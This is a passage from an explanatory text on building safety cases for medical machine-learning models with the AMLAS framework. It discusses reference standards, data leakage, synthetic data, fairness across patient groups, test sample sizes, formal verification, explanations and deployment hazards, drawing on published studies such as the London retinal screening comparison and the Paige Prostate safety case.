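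Adjudication can also produce a wrong diagnosis, since a senior doctor may persuade colleagues who were right. A later biopsy or, as in the retinal study, the patient's later history is often better evidence than a second opinion on the same image. But doctors seldom take a biopsy when they see nothing suspicious, so a dataset that relies on biopsies may leave out patients whose disease everyone missed.

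Some cases remain uncertain whatever method the team uses to label them. Discarding them makes the test easier than clinical practice, but forcing a label on them may make the result uninformative. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that when the reference answers are highly uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. The most informative approach is to keep the uncertain cases, mark them as uncertain, and report their results separately from those for clear cases. The safety case can then set a performance requirement for the clear cases and specify who decides the uncertain ones.

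The same problem arises when readers draw outlines instead of choosing a diagnosis. *Whole anterior visual pathway segmentation from high-resolution MRI using artificial intelligence* describes a reference outline that includes every point marked by any reader. Suppose the readers together marked 100 points and agreed on 80. If a model marks exactly those 80, its Dice score (a common measure of overlap) is 2 × 80 / (80 + 100), or 0.89. It would score a perfect 1 against a reference outline of only the agreed points.

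Developers who reuse a data set inherit all these choices, often without a record of them. *Position* (2026) gives the example of a well-known mushroom data set whose only labels are "edible" and "poisonous". The field guide it was based on listed the edibility of some species as unknown, but the data set does not show which ones. In AMLAS, the data generation log should preserve this kind of information, including who labelled each scan, what they could see and how they resolved disagreements.

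### Three data sets

AMLAS requires internal test data in addition to development and verification data. Developers use the internal test data to compare candidate models and decide whether one is ready for release. They resume development whenever a candidate fails on this data, so it cannot also be used for the independent check that follows.

Leakage occurs when information from one data set reaches another and makes a model look better than it is. The most obvious form is the same patient appearing in two sets. Hawkins and colleagues suggest making a cancer model robust to tilted X-rays by adding copies of each image, rotated in one-degree steps up to 15 degrees. If developers made the copies first and then divided the images at random, almost every test image would have a near-duplicate in the training data. They should divide the data by patient before they do anything else. This includes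 filling in missing blood pressures from a patient's age, because a formula fitted to all the patients would carry information from the test set into training.

Keeping the verification data hidden from the developers stops them from fitting the model to individual cases. If they learn that the model fails on a particular scan of a patient with a metal implant, they can adjust it until it gets that scan right, without making it any better at implants in general. Picardi and colleagues want a separate assurance team to gather these data and look for difficult and rare cases that might break the model, whereas developers naturally look for data that help it work.

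Paterson and colleagues say that verification data must be accurate and relevant but need not be complete or balanced, and will tend to over-represent difficult cases. Anyone writing an assurance argument can easily overlook that sensitivity measured on such data does not estimate sensitivity in the clinic. The imaging service would need both a representative sample, to test the 98% requirement, and a collection of hard cases, and would need to report the results separately. The AMLAS diagram nevertheless puts all three data sets under the same four claims, including completeness and balance, so whoever writes the argument has to specify different requirements for each set.

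Large-scale independent verification is possible. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) compared eight commercial systems that check images for eye damage caused by diabetes, using 201,438 screening visits by 126,365 people in north-east London. No company had used these images to develop its system. The companies submitted their software to a secure server, and the researchers stored the human grades elsewhere. Many of these people had more than one visit, which illustrates why dividing data by patient matters.

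### Synthetic data

When real examples are scarce, developers can generate synthetic data that imitate them. *Augmenting a prognostic deep learning system for referable diabetic retinopathy and maculopathy* describes a system that predicts which eyes will develop diabetic disease serious enough for referral. Only 232 of the 72,559 eyes in its development data developed referable retinopathy within two years, so the developers added synthetic retinal images. These images may help a model learn about a rare outcome, but the evidence that this system could predict retinopathy elsewhere still came from an external test set in which 11 real eyes developed the referable form within two years.

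In *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device*, Reich, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) set out considerations for manufacturers on behalf of an expert group convened by the PHG Foundation and the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The document is not official guidance, and it covers tabular data, not images or free text. They ask that synthetic data preserve the statistical and clinical relationships in real data (fidelity) and represent the intended patients, and that manufacturers be transparent about how they made the data. They say manufacturers should generally rely less on synthetic data as the risk of the device rises, and should seldom submit evidence to a regulator that consists of synthetic data alone. They also warn that training on synthetic patients generated from the test data causes leakage, which means the test is no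 longer independent.

Checking fidelity is difficult, as Philips found in a pilot described in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). Philips was developing a tool that drafts the summary section of a radiology report, and wanted more test reports with abnormal findings. It used a large language model to generate 4,000 synthetic reports from real ones, aiming to keep the style of each original but change the clinical findings.

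Philips first compared the synthetic reports with the real ones automatically. The distribution of diagnosis codes differed noticeably, and scores for similarity in medical meaning were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean a very close match. Philips interpreted both results as the variety it had asked for. But implausible findings could also have produced them, so these measures alone cannot show that the reports were realistic.

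Two radiologists then scored 20 pairs of real and synthetic reports. Their scores did not correlate significantly with each other, except for a negative correlation on the language of the real reports. The automatic similarity measure correlated only weakly with their judgement of clinical content (0.39, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.71). The sample was small, and the radiologists may have needed more guidance on scoring. One of them could not tell synthetic reports from real ones. This is encouraging about the style of the synthetic reports, but it is weak evidence that their findings were medically sound.

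Philips also used a language model to judge summaries written by a language model. Two radiologists checked its scores for 70 summaries and agreed with 75% of the accuracy scores and 65% of the completeness scores. The judging model tended to give high scores and to favour summaries with recommendations, even inappropriate ones such as advice to operate. The MHRA calls this risk circularity, because a model that checks another model's output may share its errors and so reinforce them. It also found that UK regulations and guidance do not define whether or how manufacturers can use synthetic data as evidence of compliance. For now, an author who cites such data should have clinicians check a sample against criteria set in advance, and should support the main performance claim with data from real patients.

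### Bias between groups of patients

*Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* points out that none of the four data properties explicitly mentions bias. A data set can pass checks on all four and still teach a model to treat one group worse. Suppose radiologists at a hospital have long overlooked early lung disease in younger patients. Scans from that hospital could come from the right machines, cover every age and contain enough examples of each disease. The labels would also pass a check by the same radiologists. A model trained on this data would learn to overlook early lung disease in younger patients.

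The NHS guidance warns manufacturers not to assume that historical data from the target hospital are unbiased. It recommends data requirements aimed specifically at bias, and asks manufacturers to consider bias at the point where the argument divides into the four properties. An author could add a fifth branch there, with a claim about each group that the hazard analysis identifies. Each claim needs support from patient counts, a check of label quality in that group and, once the model exists, the model's results for that group.

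### Tests at new sites and across groups

The London study provides such results on an unusually large scale. The eight systems' sensitivity for disease that requires referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and they flagged between 13.5% and 69.5% of patients who did not need referral. The table shows four of the systems. The sensitivity figures exclude images that people could not grade.

| System | Sensitivity, all patients | White patients | Black patients | Under 30 | 75 and over | False alarms, White patients | False alarms, Black patients |
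|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 91.0% | 83.9% | 79.4% | 88.9% | 54.4% | 37.8% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 35.8% | 48.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 82.5% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 76.2% | 10.0% | 16.3% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 89.8% | 81.9% | 32.5% | 23.6% |

DRISTi and Retmarker detected about seven percentage points more of the disease in White patients than in Black patients, but they also raised more false alarms in White patients. This would be expected if the two systems had a lower threshold for flagging White patients. EyeArt and MONA instead raised more false alarms in Black patients. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a fairness result for one product applies to another, even for the same task and the same patients. These figures are not adjusted for age, which also makes a large difference.

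The effect of these gaps on safety depends on which disease the systems missed. Rudnicka and colleagues found that most of the variation came from mild retinopathy with signs of disease near the centre of the retina. For the more severe grades, every system detected at least 95.8% of cases, and sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups, although it varied by up to seven with age. These figures largely support their conclusion that performance was equitable for medium-risk and high-risk disease. Some systems would do less well against a safety requirement that covered all referable disease.

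The reference standard has a weakness too. A second person checked every visit in which the first grader saw disease, but only 10% of those in which the first grader saw none. If the first grader missed something and a system found it, the study would usually count that as a false alarm.

A comparison with another study of MONA's software shows how much the setting can matter. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software* reports 100% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity for referable retinopathy, against 84.2% and 86.5% for referable disease in London. One experienced nurse took all the photographs in that study, whereas the London programme used routine images from a range of cameras. The software versions, settings and definitions of disease may also have differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to the photography alone. Still, a London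 hospital that relied only on the single-nurse study would have expected much higher accuracy than the London programme found.

Results also vary between sites in other specialties. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven types of model on each of their four X-ray collections and tested them on the other three. Performance fell substantially, even though they limited the images to one X-ray view to remove a known cause of such differences. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, a model for detecting a lung cancer biomarker in tissue slides had an overall AUC of 0.870 on external data. At two of the external institutions the AUC was only 0.772 and 0.808, although these had fewer than 100 slides each. Changing the slide scanner made little difference, with AUCs from 0.870 to 0.884. A data requirement that listed only scanners would have omitted the larger source of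 variation. *TRIAGE*, a review of how researchers assess clinical AI, calls for results from each site as well as a pooled average.

Some studies find no significant differences between groups. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* tested a model for neck fractures on 328 CT scans and found no significant difference in sensitivity between scanner manufacturers or age groups. But only 155 of the scans showed a fracture, which leaves few for each manufacturer. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports no significant effect of demographic factors in a trial where overall sensitivity was 92%, with a confidence interval from 79% to 97%. Since the interval is that wide for all patients together, the trial could easily have missed a gap of several points between two groups. An author can cite such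 a study as having found no difference, but needs results from larger groups to claim that the model works equally well for all of them.

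## Evidence about the model

A team with sound data still has to show that it built a suitable model and that the finished model meets its requirements. In stage 4 of AMLAS, model learning, developers create candidate models, compare them and choose one. In stage 5, model verification, people who did not develop the model use verification data to check whether it meets each ML safety requirement.

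### Justifying the choice of model

The stage 4 argument pattern rests on two claims: that the chosen model satisfies the ML safety requirements on the internal test data, and that the developers' approach was sound. The second claim divides into claims about the type of model, its parameters and the development process.

Comparing candidate models on the same data gives the most direct support for the choice of model type. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) compares six types for predicting when an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. A convolutional neural network, which detects local patterns in its input, had an AUC of 0.923. Logistic regression, which a clinician can interpret from a short list of weights, had 0.827, and the other four types had between 0.748 and 0.826. Jia and colleagues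 hold that developers should prefer an interpretable model when it performs about as well, but they chose the network here because the gap was large.

A reviewer would want to know how much effort the developers put into the alternative models. In this comparison, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored lower than a single tree (0.748 against 0.808). Forests usually do better than single trees, so the lower-scoring models may have been tuned less than the best-scoring one.

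Developers also have to justify the settings they fix before training, such as the size of the network and the rule for when to stop. Many of these settings are meant to limit overfitting. Hawkins and colleagues give the examples of stopping once the loss has barely changed for ten rounds, and of adding a penalty for every extra neuron so that training favours the simplest adequate network. Other settings involve clinical judgements. Picardi and colleagues suggest requiring the cost function used in training to reflect how dangerous each type of error is. For the invented imaging service, training would then penalise a missed urgent scan more heavily than a false alarm, and the developers would have to justify the ratio between the two penalties.

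The reliability of these comparisons depends on the validation method. In five-fold cross-validation, developers divide the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. With 1,000 urgent scans, each round uses 800 for training and 200 for testing. The method uses scarce cases efficiently and shows how much results vary between parts. However, it evaluates the training procedure using five different models, none of which is the one the hospital will use.

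Choosing the best of many candidate models also inflates the chosen model's test score. Suppose the service requires 98% sensitivity and a candidate's true sensitivity is 97%. On 200 urgent cases, it will still score 98% or more about 28% of the time. If the developers try ten such candidates and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 98% is 96%. Models trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but a good internal test result is still weaker evidence than it looks.

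### The development log

AMLAS requires developers to record and justify these decisions in a model development log. For example, they might record that they set the threshold at a certain score to keep false alarms on the development data below a certain number. Picardi and colleagues observe that most machine-learning projects lack even the version control routine in ordinary software. They want the log to record what changed in each round of training, which problem prompted the change and why the developers expected it to help. New team members can then learn from failed experiments, and a reviewer can see what the team did about a known fault.

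The log should also include abandoned candidates, because a reviewer needs to know how many models the team tried to judge the selected model's score.

A log can contain weak reasons as well as strong ones. In the road-sign example, Paterson and colleagues start from a network developed for an autonomous truck because they believe the driving scenes are similar enough. An imaging team might similarly start from a model trained at another hospital. The log would show that the developers had considered whether the two settings were similar enough, but only a comparison with a model trained from scratch would show whether they were right. The AMLAS pattern cites the log as the evidence for all three claims about the development approach, so those claims depend on a document written by the people whose work is under review.

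Several candidate models may meet every requirement. Paterson and colleagues recommend choosing one that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other candidate has fewer misses without also having more false alarms. This rules out some candidates but seldom leaves only one. If one candidate has a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 92%, and another has 99% and 90%, the choice depends on how delays and false alarms affect patients, so clinicians should help make it.

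### Independent verification

The stage 5 pattern starts from one ML safety requirement, such as the 98% sensitivity derived earlier from the tolerable number of harmful delays. Each requirement has its own copy of the pattern and is supported by testing, formal verification or both. A separate claim is that verification was independent of development.

Hawkins and colleagues ask for more independent testing when the model is more critical. For a less critical model, the company that built it might run the tests itself, using scans from a different hospital. For a more critical one, separate engineers or a separate organisation would run them. Rudnicka and colleagues' London comparison of eight systems for diabetic eye disease came close to the higher level of independence, since the researchers had no commercial interest in any of the systems. However, they invited 25 companies and only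 eight took part, so the good results may not extend to the other companies' products.

The 2025 version of the pattern has three supporting claims for testing: the results meet the requirement, the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement, and the test platform represents the one in use. For example, if the hospital's network compresses scans before the model receives them, a test on uncompressed files does not support the claim about the platform. The 2021 guidance left the sufficiency of the test data to the verification log. Sufficiency is harder to overlook as a separate claim, which is also the natural place for a sample size calculation.

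### How many urgent cases?

A team that tests a model on 149 urgent cases and sees no misses can claim with 95% confidence that the model's sensitivity is at least 98%. A model with a true sensitivity of exactly 98% would find all n urgent cases with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is just over 5% for 148 cases and just under 5% for 149, and a model with lower sensitivity would pass even less often.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and come from the setting where the hospital will use the model. Ten scans of one patient do not count as ten independent cases, nor do ten copies of one scan with different amounts of blur. The calculation also assumes that the reference standard is correct and that the model and threshold stay fixed throughout the test.

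Since 5% of the service's scans are urgent, collecting 149 urgent cases takes an average of 2,980 consecutive scans, or about eight weeks at 20,000 scans a year. To make the same claim about a group that makes up one patient in ten, the team would need about 29,800 scans, which would take a year and a half. Specificity is easier to establish because about 2,830 of the same 2,980 scans are not urgent.

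The no-miss test needs the fewest cases, but it often rejects good models. A model with a true sensitivity of 99%, above the required 98%, has only a 22% chance of finding all 149 cases. A larger test that allows some misses is more likely to pass such a model. Passing any test in the table gives 95% confidence that the model's sensitivity is at least 98%.

| Misses allowed | Urgent cases needed | Consecutive scans, on average | Chance that a model with 99% sensitivity passes |
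|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 2,980 | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 4,720 | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 6,260 | 39% |
| 12 | 969 | 19,380 | 82% |

A test that a good model will probably pass therefore needs nearly a year of the service's scans. The developers could instead aim for a sensitivity well above 99%, which would make a smaller test easier to pass. Alternatively, the service could pool cases with other hospitals if it can justify assuming that they are similar.

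The team has to choose the design before it sees any results. Suppose it plans for 149 cases, finds one miss and then continues to 236, where one miss is allowed. With two chances to pass, a model whose true sensitivity is only 98% would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. A stricter requirement also takes more cases. To show 99% sensitivity, the no-miss test needs 299 urgent cases.

Published trials often include too few patients with the disease to support a high sensitivity requirement. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* covers three studies of one system, with sensitivities of 92% to 93%. In the first study, the system detected 53 of the 57 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 93% with a confidence interval of 83% to 97%. That was enough for the study's own goal of 82%, but it could not have supported a requirement of 98%, because even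 detecting all 57 patients would show only that sensitivity is at least about 95%. Claims about groups of patients require even more data. Rudnicka and colleagues calculated that they needed 200,000 consecutive screening visits to measure sensitivity for the rarest and most serious grade of disease with similar precision in three ethnic groups.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains why even a large test only approximates the failure rate in use. The true rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs, which nobody knows completely for a complex setting. A rare combination, such as an unusual bleed in a patient with a metal implant, may be missing from a test set of 149 cases and still occur in practice every few months. Burton concludes that black-box tests will typically not be enough, and that developers also need evidence about the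 model's particular weaknesses.

### Robustness to realistic changes

One way to look for weaknesses is to change the scans deliberately. Picardi and colleagues give the example of a camera that must still classify objects with at least 98% accuracy when its lens has a scratch of up to one millimetre. The developers add artificial scratches to the training images but test with images taken through physically scratched lenses. Because the limit is in millimetres, an inspector can check lenses in service against it.

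The imaging service could do something similar with patient movement, which blurs scans. The test team would blur the verification scans step by step until sensitivity fell below 98%, then compare the amount of blur at that point with the blur in the service's own scans. If only one scan in 200 is blurrier than that, the service could send those scans straight to a person.

Such tests cover only the changes that somebody thought of. The retinal system failed on a scanner with sharper images, which a test that only added blur or noise could easily have missed. Simulated changes can also differ from real ones, so the team should check some results against scans of patients who actually moved.

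### What formal verification proves

Testing tries particular images, whereas formal verification uses mathematics to prove something about every image in a defined set. The usual property is local robustness. For a scan x and a small number ε, the proof shows that the model gives the same output for every x′ that satisfies

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a proof of local robustness with ε = 0.06 shows that no combination of changes of up to 0.06 per pixel can alter the model's result for a given scan. The proof covers far more images than anyone could test, so within its scope it is much stronger evidence than a test.

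However, the proof covers only one scan and does not extend to the next patient's. It also does not show that the output is correct, since a model that calls every scan non-urgent is perfectly robust. And the set of images it covers does not match what people would consider a small change. If a patient's head moves by one pixel, pixels along the edge of the skull may go from black to white, a change far larger than 0.06, although a radiologist would see the same picture. Hawkins and colleagues make the same point about road scenes, where a guarantee about pixel values reveals little about performance in rain.

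In diagnosis, some small changes to the input should change the output. Picardi and colleagues give an example requirement that a small change to any input should not change the result. A faint early bleed may differ only slightly in brightness from healthy tissue, so a model that met this requirement too strictly could miss it. Making a model more robust can also reduce its accuracy. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on everyday photographs in which training a model to resist small perturbations raised its ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3%.

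Some tools express ε in more meaningful units. Paterson and colleagues use one called DeepCert, which replaces arbitrary pixel changes with a mathematical model of fog. It can show that fog below a certain level does not cause any image in the verification set to be misclassified. An equivalent for scans might use blur or contrast. The result would still apply only to the scans examined, and only as far as the formula resembles real changes in blur or contrast.

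Under the AMLAS pattern, an author who offers a formal proof must also justify the translation of the safety requirement into a formal property, and show that the mathematical model represents both the learned model and its operating environment. According to Paterson and colleagues, current formal verification methods do not scale to the large networks in many industrial applications, though Jia and colleagues cite a survey that includes some tools able to handle millions of neurons.

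Formal verification works better for models with few inputs. Hawkins and colleagues report that engineers proved that a neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions gives no inconsistent alerts in some regions of its input space. A diagnostic model that uses a dozen blood results would be a more promising candidate than one that reads scans. Developers of the blood-test model might try to prove that a rise in a marker of infection never lowers the predicted risk of sepsis.

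### Arguing from expected use

Dong and colleagues combine robustness evidence with information about how people will use the model, and estimate the probability that it misclassifies the next input. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, and calculate

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

Here λ is the overall probability of misclassification, Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability of an error within that cell. The probabilities Op₁ to Opₘ make up the operational profile, which describes expected use. Dong and colleagues estimate this profile from operational data and estimate each λᵢ by running the model on random points in the cell. They then combine the estimates and their uncertainties into an upper bound on λ, which can support a claim in a safety case.

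A simplified version would suit the imaging service. Suppose the team sorts urgent scans into three kinds and measures how often the model misses each kind.

| Kind of urgent scan | Miss rate | Share of urgent scans now | Share if implants become more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1% | 90% | 86% |
| Blurred | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| With a metal implant | 20% | 2% | 6% |
| All urgent scans | | 1.7% missed | 2.5% missed |

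With the present mix, sensitivity is 98.3% and the model meets its requirement. If implants become more common, sensitivity falls to 97.5% and the unchanged model no longer meets the requirement. This approach also gives the team a use for its collection of difficult cases. But each miss rate must be estimated from enough cases of its own, and the reliability of the total depends on how well the shares are estimated.

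The full method requires more assumptions, and Dong and colleagues state seven of them. One is that all the inputs in a cell have the same correct label, on the grounds that real objects of different classes always differ by some minimum distance. This is plausible for a stop sign and a parking sign, but doubtful for a healthy scan and one with very early disease, where experts may not agree on the label.

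Many cells contain no labelled example. In these cells, the method treats the model's most common answer as correct, so a model that is consistently wrong there counts as right. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where the model performs very badly. The assumption may help explain why the method's estimate was lower than the measured test error in their main worked example, a simple problem with two input values and 62,500 cells. The method put the probability of misclassification at 0.49%, with an upper bound barely higher, while the model's test error was 1.8%.

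Images have too many possible cells to examine, so Dong and colleagues compress each picture to a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and evaluate a random sample of regions. Their main case studies are a simulated underwater robot and a small ground vehicle. For a diagnostic model, a representative test on real patients requires fewer assumptions and deserves more weight. The reliability calculation is most useful as a supplement that shows where the errors come from and how a different mix of patients would affect them.

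### A pattern for interpretability

Some verification questions concern people's understanding of the model. Ward and Habli distinguish a transparent model, which is simple enough for a person to follow, from an explainable one, where a separate method explains the model's behaviour. Developers looking for faults mostly need global explanations, which describe the whole model. A clinician with a patient needs a local explanation, which describes one output.

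The top claim of Ward and Habli's pattern is that the {ML model} is sufficiently {interpretable} in the intended {context}. They support it with three claims, shown here with their content for the retinal system.

| Claim | What the author has to show | Retinal system |
|---|---|---|
| Right method | The method gives the type of explanation required, and is faithful to how the model works | The system first maps the tissues and then recommends a referral, as clinicians do |
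| Right context | Explanations reach the right audience, at the right time and in the right setting | Retinal clinicians receive the map in the clinic, with every recommendation |
| Right format | The audience can understand the explanation | The tissue map is already a familiar part of the clinical process |

The pattern is useful because it separates questions that the word "interpretable" combines. A faithful explanation is little help if only the developers can access it, and an explanation that satisfies clinicians may be false. In the retinal example, Ward and Habli regard the method as faithful by definition, since the explanation is the structure of the system itself. This is true only of the order of the two steps, not of what happens inside either network.

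The example also lacks a test with clinicians. Hawkins and colleagues suggest showing clinicians the maps without the diagnosis to see whether they can interpret them.

### Explanations as safety evidence

Jia and colleagues also use explanations as evidence in a partial safety argument for the ventilator model. The safety requirement is a timely prediction of readiness, since removing the breathing tube too early or too late can harm the patient.

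The team first used an explanation method to decide which patients belonged in the training data. They trained one model with, and one without, patients whose tube had to be put back within 48 hours, then picked a test case for which the two models gave different predictions. The model trained with these patients wrongly predicted that the test patient was ready. The team then used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example pushed the model towards or away from the correct answer. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients whose tube had been put back, so the team left this group out of the training data. The reasoning is sensible, but it relies heavily on one test case, chosen because the models' predictions differed.

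The level of sedation had the largest average influence on the model's prediction, followed by the oxygen concentration, the ventilator mode and two measures of airway pressure. Age, gender and ethnicity had almost no influence. Clinicians and published guidance supported this ranking, which makes it less likely that the model relies on something absurd but does not rule out subtler problems. For example, clinicians choose the ventilator mode and may change it once they have decided to remove the breathing tube, so the model could partly be predicting their decision instead of the patient's condition.

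As evidence of robustness, Jia and colleagues generated counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a patient's data that reverse the prediction. In three examples for one patient, at least five of the 25 inputs had to change. They accept that one patient is not enough. Failing to find a smaller change also does not prove that none exists, and only formal verification could prove that.

The resulting argument leaves the claims about data management and technical validation undeveloped. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable but cannot assure safety by themselves. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one could replace the model.

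### Do explanations help clinicians?

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still mislead. Ward and Habli themselves warn that explanations may not capture causes, that several may fit the same model equally well, and that a tiny change to the input can produce a very different one. Heatmaps, a common form of explanation, colour the parts of an image that most affected the output. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, describes heatmaps that highlighted surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artefacts. These show a developer a fault to fix, but a clinician is more likely to see a heatmap that happens to cover the tumour and assume that the model recognised the tumour for the right reasons.

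Experiments give limited support to the idea that explanations help clinicians catch errors. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians judged written cases of acute respiratory failure, some with advice from a deliberately biased model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that, among 457 clinicians, biased advice with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. *AI Consilium* (2026) explains that the biased advice caused the harm and the visual explanations failed to remove it. The study is therefore evidence against explanations as a safeguard, but it does not show that they reduced accuracy further.

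Explanations also add little when the model is mostly right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with a model's prediction and 88.5% accurate with a heatmap as well. Of the changes that the heatmaps prompted surgeons to make to their decisions, 31% were wrong. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians diagnosing genetic syndromes found the explanations useful, but their performance hardly improved. A satisfaction survey is therefore not good evidence that explanations make a system safer.

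Written explanations bring a similar risk. *AI Consilium* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations, despite containing errors, made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis.

Other results on explanations are more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* includes a study that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who were given explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. The review also links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that seem very reassuring. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* finds that the most consistent influences are whether the AI is correct and what clinicians thought of AI beforehand. The effect of an explanation seems to depend on its design and the task, so evidence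 from one product transfers poorly to another.

A safety case that relies on explanations needs a test with the intended users, and the test must include cases that the model gets wrong. It can also include wrong explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the reasons attached to a recommended dose without telling the clinicians, and measured how the false reasons affected their decisions.

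The imaging service could show its staff urgent scans that the model had failed to flag, some with a heatmap and some without, and measure the share they catch. If a reassuring heatmap lowered that share from the assumed 75% to 50%, the requirement would rise to 99% and the no-miss test would roughly double in size.

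## Evidence from use in the clinic

A model that passes verification has met its requirements on stored scans, often on the test team's own computers. In stage 6 of AMLAS, model deployment, the team connects the model to the hospital's equipment and records and has to show that the component still meets its allocated safety requirements.

### Assumptions, integration tests and monitoring

The team begins with a deployment assumptions log. Paterson and colleagues want it to cover the computer that will run the model, the supporting software, the devices that supply the model's input and the likely mix of inputs. For the invented imaging service, the log might state that scans arrive uncompressed, that 5% are urgent and that staff catch 75% of the urgent scans the model misses.

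The team then checks the real platform against the log and tests the connected system. In the road-sign example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the model's weights less precisely, so the developers repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware. A hospital could send the verification scans along the same route as patients' scans and compare the outputs with the original results. Any difference would point to a fault along that route, such as a network that compresses or crops the images.

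The stage 6 argument pattern supports its main claim with three others: differences between the planned and real platforms do no harm, integration testing shows that the deployment is sufficient, and somebody will manage any violation of the assumptions throughout the component's life. The diagram cites documents as evidence for the first two claims but none for the third. Paterson and colleagues suggest using the assumptions log to show that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct. The log can show what a hospital should monitor, but not whether anyone is monitoring it.

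Monitoring has two parts. Online monitoring compares the model's performance in use with its ML safety requirements, and the wider system needs a fallback if performance drops. Offline monitoring checks for changes in the clinic that make the requirements themselves unsuitable. The rise in urgent scans described earlier is one such change. Online monitoring would not detect a problem, because the model's sensitivity stayed at 98%.

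### The prostate pathway and its hazards

The most detailed published example of this stage in diagnosis concerns Paige Prostate, a commercial system that helps pathologists examine prostate biopsies. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) analysed the system's use at one of three NHS trusts in England. The team came from York, Oxford and Paige itself.

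A clinician takes several needle samples from the prostate. The laboratory slices and stains them, then scans the slides. Paige's detection module labels each slide as suspicious or not. On a suspicious slide, it marks the point most likely to be cancer and provides a tissue map that fades out the areas it classifies as benign. A second module then measures the tumour and estimates its Gleason score, which describes how aggressive the cancer looks and in practice runs from 6 to 10. The pathologist sees all this only after clicking an "AI button", and makes the patient's final diagnosis from all the slides together.

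Jia and colleagues applied the SHARD guidewords to this clinical pathway to look for hazards, and then to the flow of data between computer systems to find technical causes. A team with clinical, machine-learning and safety backgrounds rated each hazard.

| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: Cancer on a slide, no flag | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| H2: Benign slide flagged as suspicious | Low | Significant | Moderate |
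| H3: Correct flag, but the marked point is benign | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| H4: Correct flag, too little tissue marked | Low | Minor | Minor |
| H5: Correct flag, too much tissue marked | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| H6: Correct flag, only benign tissue marked | Low | Minor | Minor |
| H7: Correct flag, Gleason score differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| H8: Late output | Low | Negligible | Minor |

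Three patients' slides showed that some of these hazards occur in practice. In the first case, Paige flagged a benign, inflamed slide (H2), although the patient did have cancer in another sample. In the second, it correctly flagged a slide but marked a benign point instead of the tumour, which was 0.6 mm across (H3). The tissue map included the tumour, along with some benign tissue (H5). In the third, Paige gave a Gleason score of 8 and the pathologist gave 7 (H7). None of the cases shows H4, where the map leaves out part of the tumour. The team names fragmented samples as one possible cause.

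### What regulatory approval left open

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved Paige's detection module as a second reader, which a pathologist consults after reaching a diagnosis. The module's British and European marks also allowed concurrent use, in which the pathologist can see the output from the start. The grading module had the British and European marks but no FDA approval. These approvals gave some confidence in how Paige developed the product, but no regulator could examine how each hospital would connect it.

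The three trusts each connected Paige's system differently. The trust covered by the safety case did not want Paige to have patients' identities, so the hospital's systems removed them from the slides and matched the results to patients afterwards. This local decision protected privacy but created a new way for one patient's result to appear under another's name. To prevent this, the hospital's IT staff added a "contextual launch", a unique link in each patient's record that opens only that patient's results.

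Jia and colleagues also describe some hazards as impossible to identify during development, and Paterson and colleagues cite H4 as a hazardous condition that nobody identified at the design stage. Paige's own hazard log supports a more modest conclusion, because it already had a general entry for false quantification or grading, which H4 to H7 divide into more specific hazards. Three of these concern the tissue map, which the FDA-approved version lacked, and a careful developer could have listed them when adding the map. The hospital's analysis was still useful, because a pathologist can learn what to look for from "too little tissue marked" but not from "false quantification".

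### The argument and its missing evidence

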